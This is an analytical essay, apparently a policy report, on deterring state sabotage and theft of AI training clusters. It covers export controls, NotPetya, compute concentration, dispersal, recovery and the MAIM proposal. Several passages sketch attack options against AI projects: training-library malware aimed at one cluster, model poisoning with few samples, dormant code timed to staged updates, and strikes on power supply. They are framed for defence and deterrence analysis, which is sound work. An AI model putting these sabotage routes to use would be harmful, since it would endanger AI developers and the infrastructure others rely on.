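Yoo and Lee support their statistics with two case histories. North Korean spying on foreign technology rose sharply in 2013, the year the UN tightened its export controls, and hackers stole plans for the F-15 fighter over the next few years. But North Korea was also building nuclear weapons, which could explain both the controls and the theft. The US tightened controls on exports to China of goods for military use in 2007, and the first major Chinese theft of technology in the dataset came the following year. After new restrictions on chips in 2022, the Chinese group APT41 reportedly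 increased its attacks on American semiconductor companies.

The link between export controls and theft fits the Chinese record less well in 2016, when known Chinese operations against the United States fell sharply after the agreement between Xi and Obama, although many American export controls were still in place. Yoo and Lee's dataset doesn't list China as a target of American export sanctions until 2017, so it misses much of this history. Their study gives good reason to expect that export controls increase attempts at theft, but the figure of 2.5 is too uncertain to use as a forecast for AI.

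### NotPetya and the risk of spillover

NotPetya is the clearest case of a cyber attack spreading beyond its target. On 27 June 2017, attackers used an update to M.E.Doc, a popular Ukrainian accounting program, to release malware that wiped computers. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but victims who paid could not recover their files. The malware spread by itself from one computer to the next, and many foreign companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to their worldwide networks.

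The NotPetya attack forced the Danish shipping company Maersk to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. It also disrupted the drug company Merck and FedEx's European business. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. Soesanto notes that the United States and its closest intelligence allies publicly blamed Russian military intelligence. The Russian state oil company Rosneft reported an attack on its own computers the same day NotPetya struck.

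The NotPetya attackers should have expected some damage outside Ukraine. Foreign companies used M.E.Doc to pay Ukrainian taxes, and only a month earlier WannaCry, another self-spreading program, had infected computers around the world. WannaCry, which American officials blamed on North Korea, also caused disruption in China, North Korea's most important trading partner. Foreseeable damage to other countries did not stop either attack.

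Ukrainian and Western companies bore most of the damage from NotPetya, and Russia had much less to lose from the disruption at Maersk than Denmark did, so the attack doesn't show that a state will ignore serious harm to itself. The attackers may also have misjudged how far the malware would spread. Entanglement deters through the harm an attacker expects to suffer, so it can't prevent an attack whose effects the attacker badly underestimates.

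Russia seems to have been more careful later. In 2022 Microsoft, which was helping to defend Ukrainian networks, said Russia had confined its destructive malware to particular networks inside Ukraine. Fear of drawing NATO into the war could explain this at least as well as concern for Russia's own economy. The restraint was also incomplete, since an attack on the Viasat satellite network on the day of the invasion disabled modems across Europe and cut remote access to thousands of German wind turbines.

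An attacker can also avoid spillover without giving up the attack. Stuxnet's makers mostly did so by writing it for specific equipment. Someone who hid malicious code in a software library used to train AI models could likewise make it run only on one company's cluster. The attacker could privately warn its own country's companies not to install the update, but if they all avoided it, investigators might work out who was responsible. A state that worries about spillover may therefore choose a narrower weapon, which takes more preparation and raises C, instead of leaving the target alone.

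### Dependence in the AI supply chain

AI companies in the United States and China rely on many of the same suppliers, and some of what they depend on comes directly from the other country.

| Input | Main suppliers | Who depends on them |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | American companies design most of the best ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan | American AI companies and, where the rules allow, Chinese ones |
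| Chipmaking machines | ASML in the Netherlands, with American and Japanese companies | TSMC and other advanced chipmakers |
| Fast memory for AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | Makers of AI chips |
| Refined rare earths | China, which produces about nine-tenths of the world's supply | Makers of magnets, hard drives and chipmaking machines elsewhere |
| Cloud computing | Mostly American companies outside China | Developers worldwide, including Chinese firms that rent chips abroad |
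| Models | American companies for the most capable closed models, Chinese companies for many open-weight ones | Developers in both countries |

The table shows extensive mutual dependence, but much of it would do little to protect an American training cluster. If China sabotaged one, TSMC and ASML could keep working. Chinese companies might even find it easier to buy memory chips if the cluster's owner had to cancel an order. China would suffer if the United States then cut off its supplies, but that would be punishment, which would require the United States to identify the attacker and decide to act.

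An attack would harm China more if the cluster also ran models for paying customers, because it could interrupt services that Chinese exporters, or their customers abroad, use every day. A cluster training an unreleased model has no such customers, and few companies other than its owner would notice at first if it stopped. Yet the unreleased model may be what a rival fears most, so the most tempting target for sabotage may also be one of those least connected to the rival's own economy.

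If the owner of a training cluster also used the building to serve customers, an attacker would find it harder to stop the training run without harming others, although malicious code that affected only the training software would avoid that harm. Sharing the building would also give intruders more ways in, because customers need outside connections that the most secure training sites try to avoid.

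Serious damage to TSMC's most advanced plants in Taiwan would slow AI development in many countries and disrupt products from phones to cars, including many made in China. That gives China a strong economic reason not to disable the plants in peacetime, though it might accept the loss in a war over Taiwan.

American companies benefit from Chinese open-weight models, but this gives the United States little reason to spare the clusters behind them. An open-weight model keeps running wherever people have already downloaded it, so if the Chinese data centre that trained it were destroyed, American users would lose only later improvements. Developers who rely on a closed American model, by contrast, lose access if the data centres running it stop working.

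China could also threaten to punish an American attack on a Chinese AI project by withholding rare earths, and the United States would have reason to take that threat seriously after 2025. But if China couldn't tell who had attacked it, it would have to either punish on weak evidence or do nothing.

### How export controls change the incentives

Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, although it has changed the limits several times. The restrictions announced in November 2026 on renting chips in other countries also reduce China's use of foreign data centres.

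Such rules weaken entanglement. Suppose that Chinese companies rent computing power at the site in the covert sabotage example, so that China would lose 45 if the site were disabled. With a 40% chance of success and a response to one in three identified attacks, China would expect to gain 40 and lose 41, so it would be narrowly deterred. If the new rules forced those companies to leave and cut the harm to 10, the expected loss would fall to 27 and China would go ahead with the sabotage.

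Export controls also leave the United States with fewer punishments to threaten. If a company already can't buy American chips, the United States can't punish it for theft by cutting off its supply. The United States could still restrict other goods or access to its financial system, or offer to relax the controls if China stopped hacking. But that offer might be hard to make if American leaders wanted the controls for reasons other than hacking.

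Some American officials have argued for selling China less-advanced chips so that its developers stay dependent on American technology. These sales would give the United States something to withhold after an attack, and they might give Chinese developers less reason to steal. They would also help those developers train better models, which export controls are meant to prevent.

The effect of export controls on theft is less certain. They make stolen weights more valuable to Chinese companies by making it harder for them to train their own models. But they also reduce the weights' value by limiting how many copies of a stolen model China can run, and defenders of the controls emphasise this second effect.

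Suppose that without controls, China would have plenty of chips, its own best model would be worth 70 to it, and a stolen American frontier model would be worth 100. Theft would then add 30. Now suppose controls cut the value of its own model to 40, because its companies have fewer chips for training and use. If China could still get 90% of the stolen model's value, theft would add 50. If the chip shortage meant that it could get only 60%, theft would add 20. With these figures, controls make theft more attractive only if China can get more than 70% of the stolen model's value.

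Export controls on chips are likely to make stealing model weights more appealing for a few secret jobs that need few chips, such as planning hacking operations, and less appealing for widespread commercial use. If the controls widened the gap of about four months between the best closed models and open-weight ones, stolen weights would also stay valuable for longer, unless the controls left China with too few chips to exploit them.

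Defenders of export controls can accept that the rules encourage some spying and still think slowing China's access to computing power is worth it. Yoo and Lee themselves allow that such controls may serve short-term strategic goals, and they ask policymakers to consider the added risk of spying.

Companies whose technology the controls protect therefore need better security. Suppose Chinese hackers would make ten attempts on an AI company without the controls and 25 with them, in line with Yoo and Lee's main estimate. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 40% to 72%. To keep it at 40%, the company would have to cut each attempt's chance of success to about 2%.

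## How the concentration of AI compute changes deterrence

An attacker gains less from destroying a training cluster when the victim has more computing power, or compute, elsewhere. Losing one site out of fifty may set a company back by a few days, but losing its only site may force it to abandon the project. However, having many sites can also make an attack more likely to succeed, because the company has to divide its security budget among them.

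### Concentration by country, company, site and supplier

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone there and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share seems to be growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter citing Epoch's figures, puts it at 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they were less powerful on average.

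The Herfindahl index sums up this kind of concentration in one number. It is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 if one country has everything and close to 0 if many countries have small shares. The American and Chinese shares alone give 0.72² + 0.10² ≈ 0.53. The other countries add less than 0.02, since none of them has a larger share than China. Compute is therefore about as concentrated as if two countries each held half of it (1/0.53 ≈ 1.9). In their 2023 guidelines, American competition authorities classify a market above 0.18 as highly concentrated, although the guidelines are about prices, not sabotage.

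Pilz, Sanders and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). In their dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, the United States had 75% of the computing power and China had 15%, which gives an index of about 0.59. The dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, though they thought the shares were broadly representative.

Estimates for China are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures based on verified Chinese systems as lower bounds. Epoch's customs method doesn't depend on finding every site, but customs records don't count smuggled chips accurately. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. But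 even if China's true share were 15% and the American share 68%, the index would fall only to about 0.5.

Ownership of AI compute is less concentrated by company than by country. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If the five had equal shares, the index would be just over 0.10, and unequal shares would make it higher. The owner of a site is often not its main user. Anthropic, for example, uses Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI.

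New Carlisle is the largest AI data centre by power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing equipment at about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 in Tennessee at 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

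However, no single site holds much of the world's compute. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI tracked in July had the computing power of about 12 million H100s, or 27% of the world's total. That implies a world total of about 44 million, of which Colossus 2, the largest site by computing power, has about 1.2 million, or less than 3%. By September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* dataset covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

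Suppliers are far more concentrated than sites. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Concentration in software is harder to measure, but most developers outside Google train models with the same few tools, such as the programming library PyTorch and Nvidia's CUDA.

| Level | Estimate | Herfindahl index |
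|---|---|---|
| Country | United States 72%, China about 10% | About 0.53 |
| Company | Five American companies own 71% between them | At least 0.10 |
| Site | The largest has under 3% | Under 0.03 |
| Chip designer | Nvidia has over 60% | At least 0.36 |
| Chip manufacturer | TSMC makes almost every leading chip | Close to 1 |

The low figure for sites may reassure a government that worries about losing AI services in general. It is less reassuring for a company training a model, because a state that fears that model only has to disrupt the sites that train it, and there may be just one or two.

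### Why a vulnerable asset invites attack

The RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter explained in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) why a powerful asset can make an attack more likely. He disputed the common belief that nuclear weapons had made a major war unthinkable, arguing that an enemy is deterred only by the weapons that would survive its first strike, receive the order to retaliate and get through its defences. If a surprise attack could destroy most American bombers on the ground, adding more to the same few bases would do little to deter the attack and would give the enemy more to gain from it.

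Wohlstetter's argument about bomber bases applies only in part to AI. As with those bases, one successful attack on a giant training cluster could remove a large part of a rival's strength, which raises the benefit B in the condition for deterrence. But the bombers were also the means of retaliation. A country that loses a training cluster still has its missiles and can still impose sanctions, so the attacker can't escape punishment by striking first.

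Concentrating AI compute could weaken deterrence if armed forces came to depend on the same clusters. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* describes American forces using AI for logistics, planning and choosing targets. If they also needed it to investigate a cyber attack and plan the response, an attacker that disabled the right data centres might face less retaliation. Armed forces could reduce the incentive for such an attack by keeping copies of their models on separate, smaller systems.

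Large sites are also easy to find. Epoch locates them with satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and sometimes estimates their power from the visible cooling equipment. A foreign intelligence service can use the same methods and others. Epoch finds it much harder to track sites that use less than 100 megawatts, so a company that used many small sites would be harder to map. Using small sites would help most against bombs and drones, because a hacker needs to know which computers control the training run, and satellite images don't show that.

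Concentrating compute helps the defender in two ways. A company with one site can spend its whole security budget there, on better guards, better monitoring and a single isolated network. And because losing the site would be a disaster, an attacker has more reason to believe that the victim's government would retaliate.

### One site or four

An invented example shows how these effects compare. Suppose that an attack on a site with defence budget d succeeds with probability

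p = 1 / (1 + d)

Suppose an attack on an undefended site always succeeds, and each extra unit of defence lowers the attacker's chance of success by less than the one before. A company with a total defence budget of 4 can put all its compute, worth 1, in one site, or divide both the compute and the budget equally among four. An attack succeeds with probability 1/5 against the single site and 1/2 against any one of the four.

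| | One site | Four sites |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from one sabotage attack | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| Expected loss from one attack on every site | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss from four attacks in total | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| Chance that one attempt at theft succeeds | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one of four attempts at theft succeeds | 0.59 | 0.94 |

Dispersing compute across four sites helps against a single act of sabotage. The attack is more likely to succeed, but it destroys only a quarter of the compute. Dispersal is also slightly better against four attacks. If the attacker hits each site once, the company expects to lose 50% of its compute. That is more than the 20% it would expect to lose from one attack on a single site, but less than the 59% it would expect to lose from four attacks there, if each had an independent chance of success.

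Dispersal makes theft easier. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, and if each site has one, the thief can take it from any of them. If the thief tries all four sites, at least one attempt will almost always succeed. To bring the chance of theft back down to 0.59, the company would have to defend each of the four sites as well as it defended the single one, which would cost 16 units instead of 4.

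The company could avoid this if no site held the complete weights. If each of the four sites held a quarter of them, a thief would have to breach all four, which has a probability of 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06. But the usual methods for training across distant sites give each site a full copy, because splitting one copy between sites means sending data between them much more often. Companies also run finished models in many places to serve customers, so they may already have most of the extra risk of theft even if they train each model in one building.

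The example also assumes that defences at one site do nothing for the others, but better software or staff vetting can protect every site at once. If the company spent half the budget on such measures, each of the four sites would have defences worth 2.5 instead of 1. The company would then lose 0.07 on average from one sabotage attack, and the chance that at least one of four attempted thefts succeeds would fall from 0.94 to 0.74.

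If a dispersed company uses all four sites for a single training run, and the run stalls whenever a site fails, an attacker has to breach only one of them. A single attack then has a 50% chance of stopping the run, compared with 20% if the run used one well-defended site. Spreading training over several sites protects against sabotage only if the run can continue without one of them.

Dispersal may also weaken the threat of punishment if governments respond less often to smaller attacks. Suppose an attack costs the attacker 2, destroying all the compute is worth 100 to it, the victim identifies the attacker 30% of the time, and a response would cost the attacker 100. If the government responded to 80% of identified attacks on the single site, the attacker would expect to gain 20 and lose 26, so it would hold back. If the government responded to only 30% of identified attacks on one of the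 four sites, the attacker would expect to gain 12.5 and lose 11, so it would attack. The government would have to respond to more than 35% of identified attacks to deter it. Officials who welcome dispersal because each attack does less damage therefore still have to be willing to respond to those smaller attacks.

### Failures that strike every site at once

Splitting compute among four sites gives little protection if the same flaw lets an attacker into all of them. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), the security specialist Dan Geer and six co-authors warned that most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's software, so one flaw could expose nearly all of them. They called this a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. The trade association that published their paper represented several of Microsoft's competitors, but the argument applies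 whoever makes the dominant product.

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights around the world. An attacker who controlled such an update could have done the same on purpose, as the attackers behind NotPetya did through an update to Ukrainian accounting software.

In the four-site example, if the sites share a flaw, a method that works on one works on all of them. The attacker then has a 50% chance of disabling all the compute with little more effort than attacking one site. The expected loss is half the compute, compared with a fifth for the concentrated site, so splitting the compute across four sites gives no protection.

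Training clusters share operating systems, and sites that use the same chips usually also run the same drivers and management software. They may have cooling controls from the same supplier, and they train on the same data. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites research showing that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of corrupted samples, however large the training set. A bigger training run is therefore a more valuable target but no harder to poison, and spreading it over more sites gives no protection against poisoning.

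AI models may themselves become a shared weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that only a handful of companies build the models that other sectors depend on, so a flaw in one model can spread through all the code built on it. If rival AI companies used the same model to write their cluster management software, they might all introduce the same flaw.

Diversification reduces this risk but makes a partial loss more likely. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of finding a usable flaw in any given type of cluster. A company that uses one type everywhere has a 20% chance of losing everything. If it uses two types equally, and their flaws are independent, the chance of losing everything falls to 4%, but the chance of losing at least half rises to 36%, and the expected loss is still 20%. Diversification therefore deters an attacker that wants to stop the company completely,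 but not one that would be satisfied with a delay. It also helps a thief, who now has a 36% chance of finding a way to the weights.

A company can diversify its chips, but doing so is expensive. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, which Broadcom supplies. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. A company that uses both TPUs and Nvidia chips has to adapt its software to each, and a training run can't easily move from one to the other halfway through. TSMC makes nearly all these chips, so using different designs doesn't protect a company against a flaw introduced in TSMC's factories or the loss of those factories.

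A cheaper precaution is to install updates at one site first and wait before installing them elsewhere. This works well for limiting the damage from accidents, but less well against an attacker who writes malicious code to stay inactive until every site has installed it.

### Recovery after sabotage

Suppose an attack destroys a cluster during a training run. The company needs a recent checkpoint, somewhere to resume the run and, eventually, a new cluster. These take very different amounts of time to obtain.

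After an attack, a checkpoint is the easiest thing to replace if the company keeps copies at another site. To resume training, the company needs both the weights and the running averages that the training program uses to adjust them, so a checkpoint may be several times as large as the finished model. But even a 14-terabyte checkpoint would take less than 20 minutes to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link.

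The company would also have to find out how the attacker got in, or it might resume training at a second site with the same weakness. After covert sabotage, the investigation could take longer than restoring the run.

Finding other chips is harder. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute is not used by the leading AI companies, so a victim could try to rent some of it. Most of it is already in use, though, and little of it is in sites large enough for a frontier training run. A company could also take back chips that its own customers are using, as long as the chips were close enough together. Spare capacity may become scarcer, since Epoch expects the leading companies could use a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years.

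Replacing a cluster's chips after an attack would be less of an obstacle than their price suggests. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of about 2 million H100s, compared with about 1.2 million for Colossus 2, the largest cluster in the world. At that rate, Broadcom alone could replace Colossus 2's computing power in about two months. But demand for chips already exceeds supply, so the victim would have to persuade other customers to wait. A government that considered the project vital might order suppliers to serve the victim first.

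Buildings and electrical equipment take much longer. Epoch finds that the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. Manufacturers usually build large power transformers to order, and buyers have recently waited more than two years for them. A saboteur who wants the longest delay for the least effort might therefore attack the power supply rather than the chips. An owner can reduce that delay by storing spare transformers or generating its own electricity, as some sites do with gas turbines.

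In April 2013, gunmen at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, shot and disabled 17 transformers that helped supply power to Silicon Valley. Nobody has been convicted of the attack. The utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power, and repairs took 27 days. A training cluster that depended on that substation alone might have stood idle for most of the repair period because it could not have drawn power by another route.

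The best protection against losing a site would be a training run that could continue without it. Companies have moved towards training across several data centres, but mostly to get enough power. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce, and suggested that companies might spread training over several sites because no single site could get that much power.

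By 2025 companies were already splitting single AI jobs across sites. Google said it had trained Gemini 2.5 across multiple data centres, and in November 2025 Microsoft connected its new sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated network so they could work on the same job.

According to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, China activated a more ambitious distributed computing network across 40 cities in December 2025, which supposedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl, which sells data-centre services, doesn't establish that anyone has trained a frontier model this way. Efficiency also depends heavily on the task, since many small jobs are much easier to distribute than one large training run.

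How well a run survives the loss of a site depends on how often the sites exchange updates. For a trillion-weight model whose full update is 2 terabytes, each exchange takes 16 seconds over a connection of one terabit a second. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, they spend most of their time waiting, and the run stops at once if an attacker cuts the cable. If they exchange updates every 500 steps, the waiting adds only about 0.3% to the training time, and each site can work alone for more than an hour.

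Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this second approach in *DiLoCo* (2023). Eight groups of chips trained separate copies of a model and combined their results only occasionally. They communicated about 500 times less than in ordinary training and produced an equally good model. Training also continued well when some groups dropped out. But the largest model tested had only 400 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a trillion-weight model, so the results don't prove that a frontier run would survive the loss of a site as well.

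Splitting a training run across several sites would sharply reduce the benefit of sabotage. Suppose a run has 60 days left and loses one of its four equal sites. The other three could finish it in 80 days, 20 days late. A company that had to wait two years for a new power transformer at its only site would probably be better off abandoning the run.

Companies still seem to prefer keeping their chips together. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, even though companies can now train across several sites. Large sites are cheaper to run and have faster connections between chips. A company that builds for cost and speed may get some protection from its other sites, but it has little reason to pay for a design that keeps working after an attack.

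### Unequal targets for retaliation

A government might threaten to answer sabotage by disabling one of the attacker's clusters. This seems proportionate and less dangerous than a military response, but the United States would struggle to find equivalent targets in China.

According to Liang, Epoch was tracking more than 60 of the world's largest AI data centres in July 2026, and China had only three of them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of Colossus 2's. If China destroyed Colossus 2, the United States would have to destroy about 14 sites like Horinger to take away as much computing power.

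ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. Two separate methods gave roughly this figure, although ChinaTalk is confident only that it is right within a factor of ten. Matching the loss of Colossus 2 would mean destroying about two-fifths of this total, which China would be unlikely to see as a proportionate response to an attack on one building.

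If the United States sabotaged Horinger, China could retaliate against any of dozens of American sites that are at least as valuable. Threats of retaliation in kind therefore favour the country with less compute, because it has less to lose and more targets to choose from.

But counting chips exaggerates the American disadvantage. Colossus 2 has nearly 4% of the compute in the United States, and ChinaTalk estimates that Horinger has about 3% of China's, so each country would lose a similar share. China would also find it harder to replace what it lost. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as the United States. So an American cluster might be back in operation long before a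 smaller Chinese one.

Whether the threat of retaliation in kind deters China depends on what its leaders care about. If they mainly want to narrow the gap in total compute, they might accept losing a small site in exchange for destroying a large one. If they have one important project that depends on a few scarce chips, the threat to those chips may be enough to deter them. American leaders can't easily know which is true, so they would probably combine the threat with sanctions or other measures that don't depend on finding a matching cluster.

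Retaliation in kind makes even less sense for theft. The United States could steal a Chinese company's model in return, but many of the best Chinese models are already free to download.

### Sites in other countries

Chinese companies rent a large part of their compute abroad. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access would provide about 24% of China's compute by the end of 2026 and 31% by the end of 2027. Three-quarters of the data centres involved are in South-East Asia. The institute made this estimate before the United States restricted chip rentals in November 2026, and it warns that remote access is hard to measure because cloud companies rarely identify their customers.

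These sites are poor targets for retaliation against China. An attack on a data centre in Malaysia would harm Malaysia, and perhaps an American company that owned the chips or rented space in the same building. Restricting access to American chips would be simpler, although the November restrictions already limit some of that access, which leaves less to threaten.

American companies also build abroad. IAPS expects limits on energy and construction permits to push many new AI data centres outside the West, where it thinks they will be especially vulnerable. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project that imagines possible futures for Europe, counts almost 24 gigawatts in very large projects announced elsewhere in the world, including the Gulf. That is more than the 21 gigawatts it projects for all of Europe by 2031, although it notes that companies may not complete all the announced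 projects.

After the drone strikes of March 2026, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as possible targets in the Gulf. It also threatened the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi, which Help Net Security values at $30 billion, but did not carry out the threat. In April, Epoch thought a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI compute, but could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

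A site in the Gulf gives an American company access to cheap energy and makes it less dependent on the American grid. The site is also within range of inexpensive drones, and its defence is left largely to the host government. Because the United States would have a weaker right to use force there than at home, its response rate might fall below the 35% that the four-site example required.

Wohlstetter faced a similar choice with bombers. Bases near the Soviet Union shortened the flight to the target, but Soviet aircraft could also reach them easily. A RAND study he led in the early 1950s recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the foreign bases mainly to refuel them. An AI company could likewise train its most important models at home and use foreign sites to serve customers, since it could serve them from elsewhere if it lost a site.

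But serving customers from a foreign site means keeping a copy of the weights there, which makes theft easier. The company could limit the damage by running only older or smaller models at its most exposed sites. Its foreign customers would then get worse models or slower answers, and some might prefer a less careful competitor.

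## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten sabotage to deter a rival from trying to build an AI powerful enough to dominate everyone. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

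### The case for MAIM

Superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with sole control of it could invent new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might learn to find the submarines and mobile launchers that guarantee its rivals can retaliate against a nuclear attack. If the state lost control of its AI, every other country would be in danger. Rivals would therefore see the project as a threat to their survival whether it succeeded or went wrong.

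According to the paper, the most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. Even if this only made research ten times faster, it would fit a decade of progress into a year. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either country would get far enough ahead to dominate, noting that China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote. But at ten times the speed, a country that began its recursion six months before its rival would make five years' worth of progress in that time, though the rival might still catch up by stealing the model.

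Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to act before a rival gets that far. The first two columns below follow their example escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe actions.

| Step | Examples | What the target would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones | Nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often | Faults that look ordinary |
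| Overt cyber attack | Disabling a data centre or its power supply, deleting code | An attack, perhaps without a clear culprit |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants | An attack, usually with a clear culprit |
| Broader hostilities | Striking many data centres, threatening assets unrelated to AI | The beginning of a war |

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states limit the risk of escalation by making the escalation ladder clear to each other and developing better cyber attacks, so that they have less need for missiles. It also recommends that they build large data centres far from cities, keep advanced chips away from rogue states, and let rivals inspect their sites, perhaps using AI inspectors that report only whether a site is following the rules.

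Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that states should agree not to fortify their AI projects. The precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither could expect to attack and escape retaliation. The eventual aim is to replace the standoff with slow, jointly supervised development of superintelligence.

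### Prediction and recommendation

MAIM predicts that states will threaten to sabotage dangerous AI projects and recommends that they keep those projects vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation, not advocating attacks, much as Cold War analysts could describe nuclear deterrence without wanting a nuclear war. But they also advise states to expand their cyber arsenals. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, their TIME article for general readers, predicts that MAIM will become the "default regime" and soon turns to what the United States "must make clear" to its rivals.

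Even if states do sabotage each other's AI projects, as predicted, the recommendation to leave those projects vulnerable could be a mistake, because the sabotage might lead to war.

There is little public evidence for the prediction so far, and no government is publicly known to have threatened to sabotage a rival's training run. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr writes that American officials assume they can stay ahead, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition. Hendrycks and Khoja had argued earlier, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), that security analysts in both countries understood the stakes and that cyber forces needed little excuse to prepare attacks on data centres. They may be right about the preparations, but preparations can't deter a rival that doesn't know about them.

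### Whether states can see what rivals are doing

A state that wants to sabotage only dangerous projects has to know which ones are dangerous. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) expects both the United States and China to get this wrong. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals. AI research is also scattered across many laboratories, and either government might spread false information to seem less advanced than it is.

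Spying on a project may itself raise tensions. Arnold points out that the access needed to monitor a rival's progress could also be used to steal its methods, so the rival has reason to treat monitoring as theft.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is about to achieve dominance. Intelligence agencies would detect a real bid 80% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm about a harmless project 10% of the time. An alarm would be right only about 30% of the time. Suppose also that the rival's success would do the state 1,000 units of harm, and that sabotage would have a 40% chance of preventing it but would cause the state 100 units of harm through retaliation and other effects. Attacking after an alarm would prevent about 119 units of expected harm, more than the 100 it would cause, so the state would attack even though the project was probably harmless.

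Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM, and that inspections would help. In the example, cutting false alarms from 10% to 2% would make an alarm correct 68% of the time. This is a good argument for inspections, but it doesn't remove the objection to threatening sabotage in the meantime. A government that had promised to sabotage dangerous projects would be under more pressure to act on a false alarm.

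*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds a circular argument in the case for deterrence by sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a state can't tell when to carry out the threat. MIRI suggests that a state could avoid this problem by threatening something other than sabotage until the rival opened its data centres. That would be ordinary coercion, and the rival might well refuse.

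### Whether there is a clear red line

Everyone would recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney therefore expect a rival to advance in steps too small to justify sabotage. These salami tactics also make other red lines hard to enforce.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as a red line. They also argue that a red line needn't be precise. The United States has never said exactly which cyber attacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. Courts likewise enforce laws that require "reasonable" behaviour without defining it in advance.

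The comparison with the grid is only partly convincing, because people notice a blackout, but outsiders might not notice when an AI company's last researchers stop making important decisions. The company could also keep a few people approving the AI's work and say that its research isn't fully automated.

The proposed red line may also come too late. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. MIRI notes that others think it could happen too fast for a response. Drawing the line earlier is difficult because a model trained to write better software may also become better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict these abilities, and they can improve a model considerably after training.

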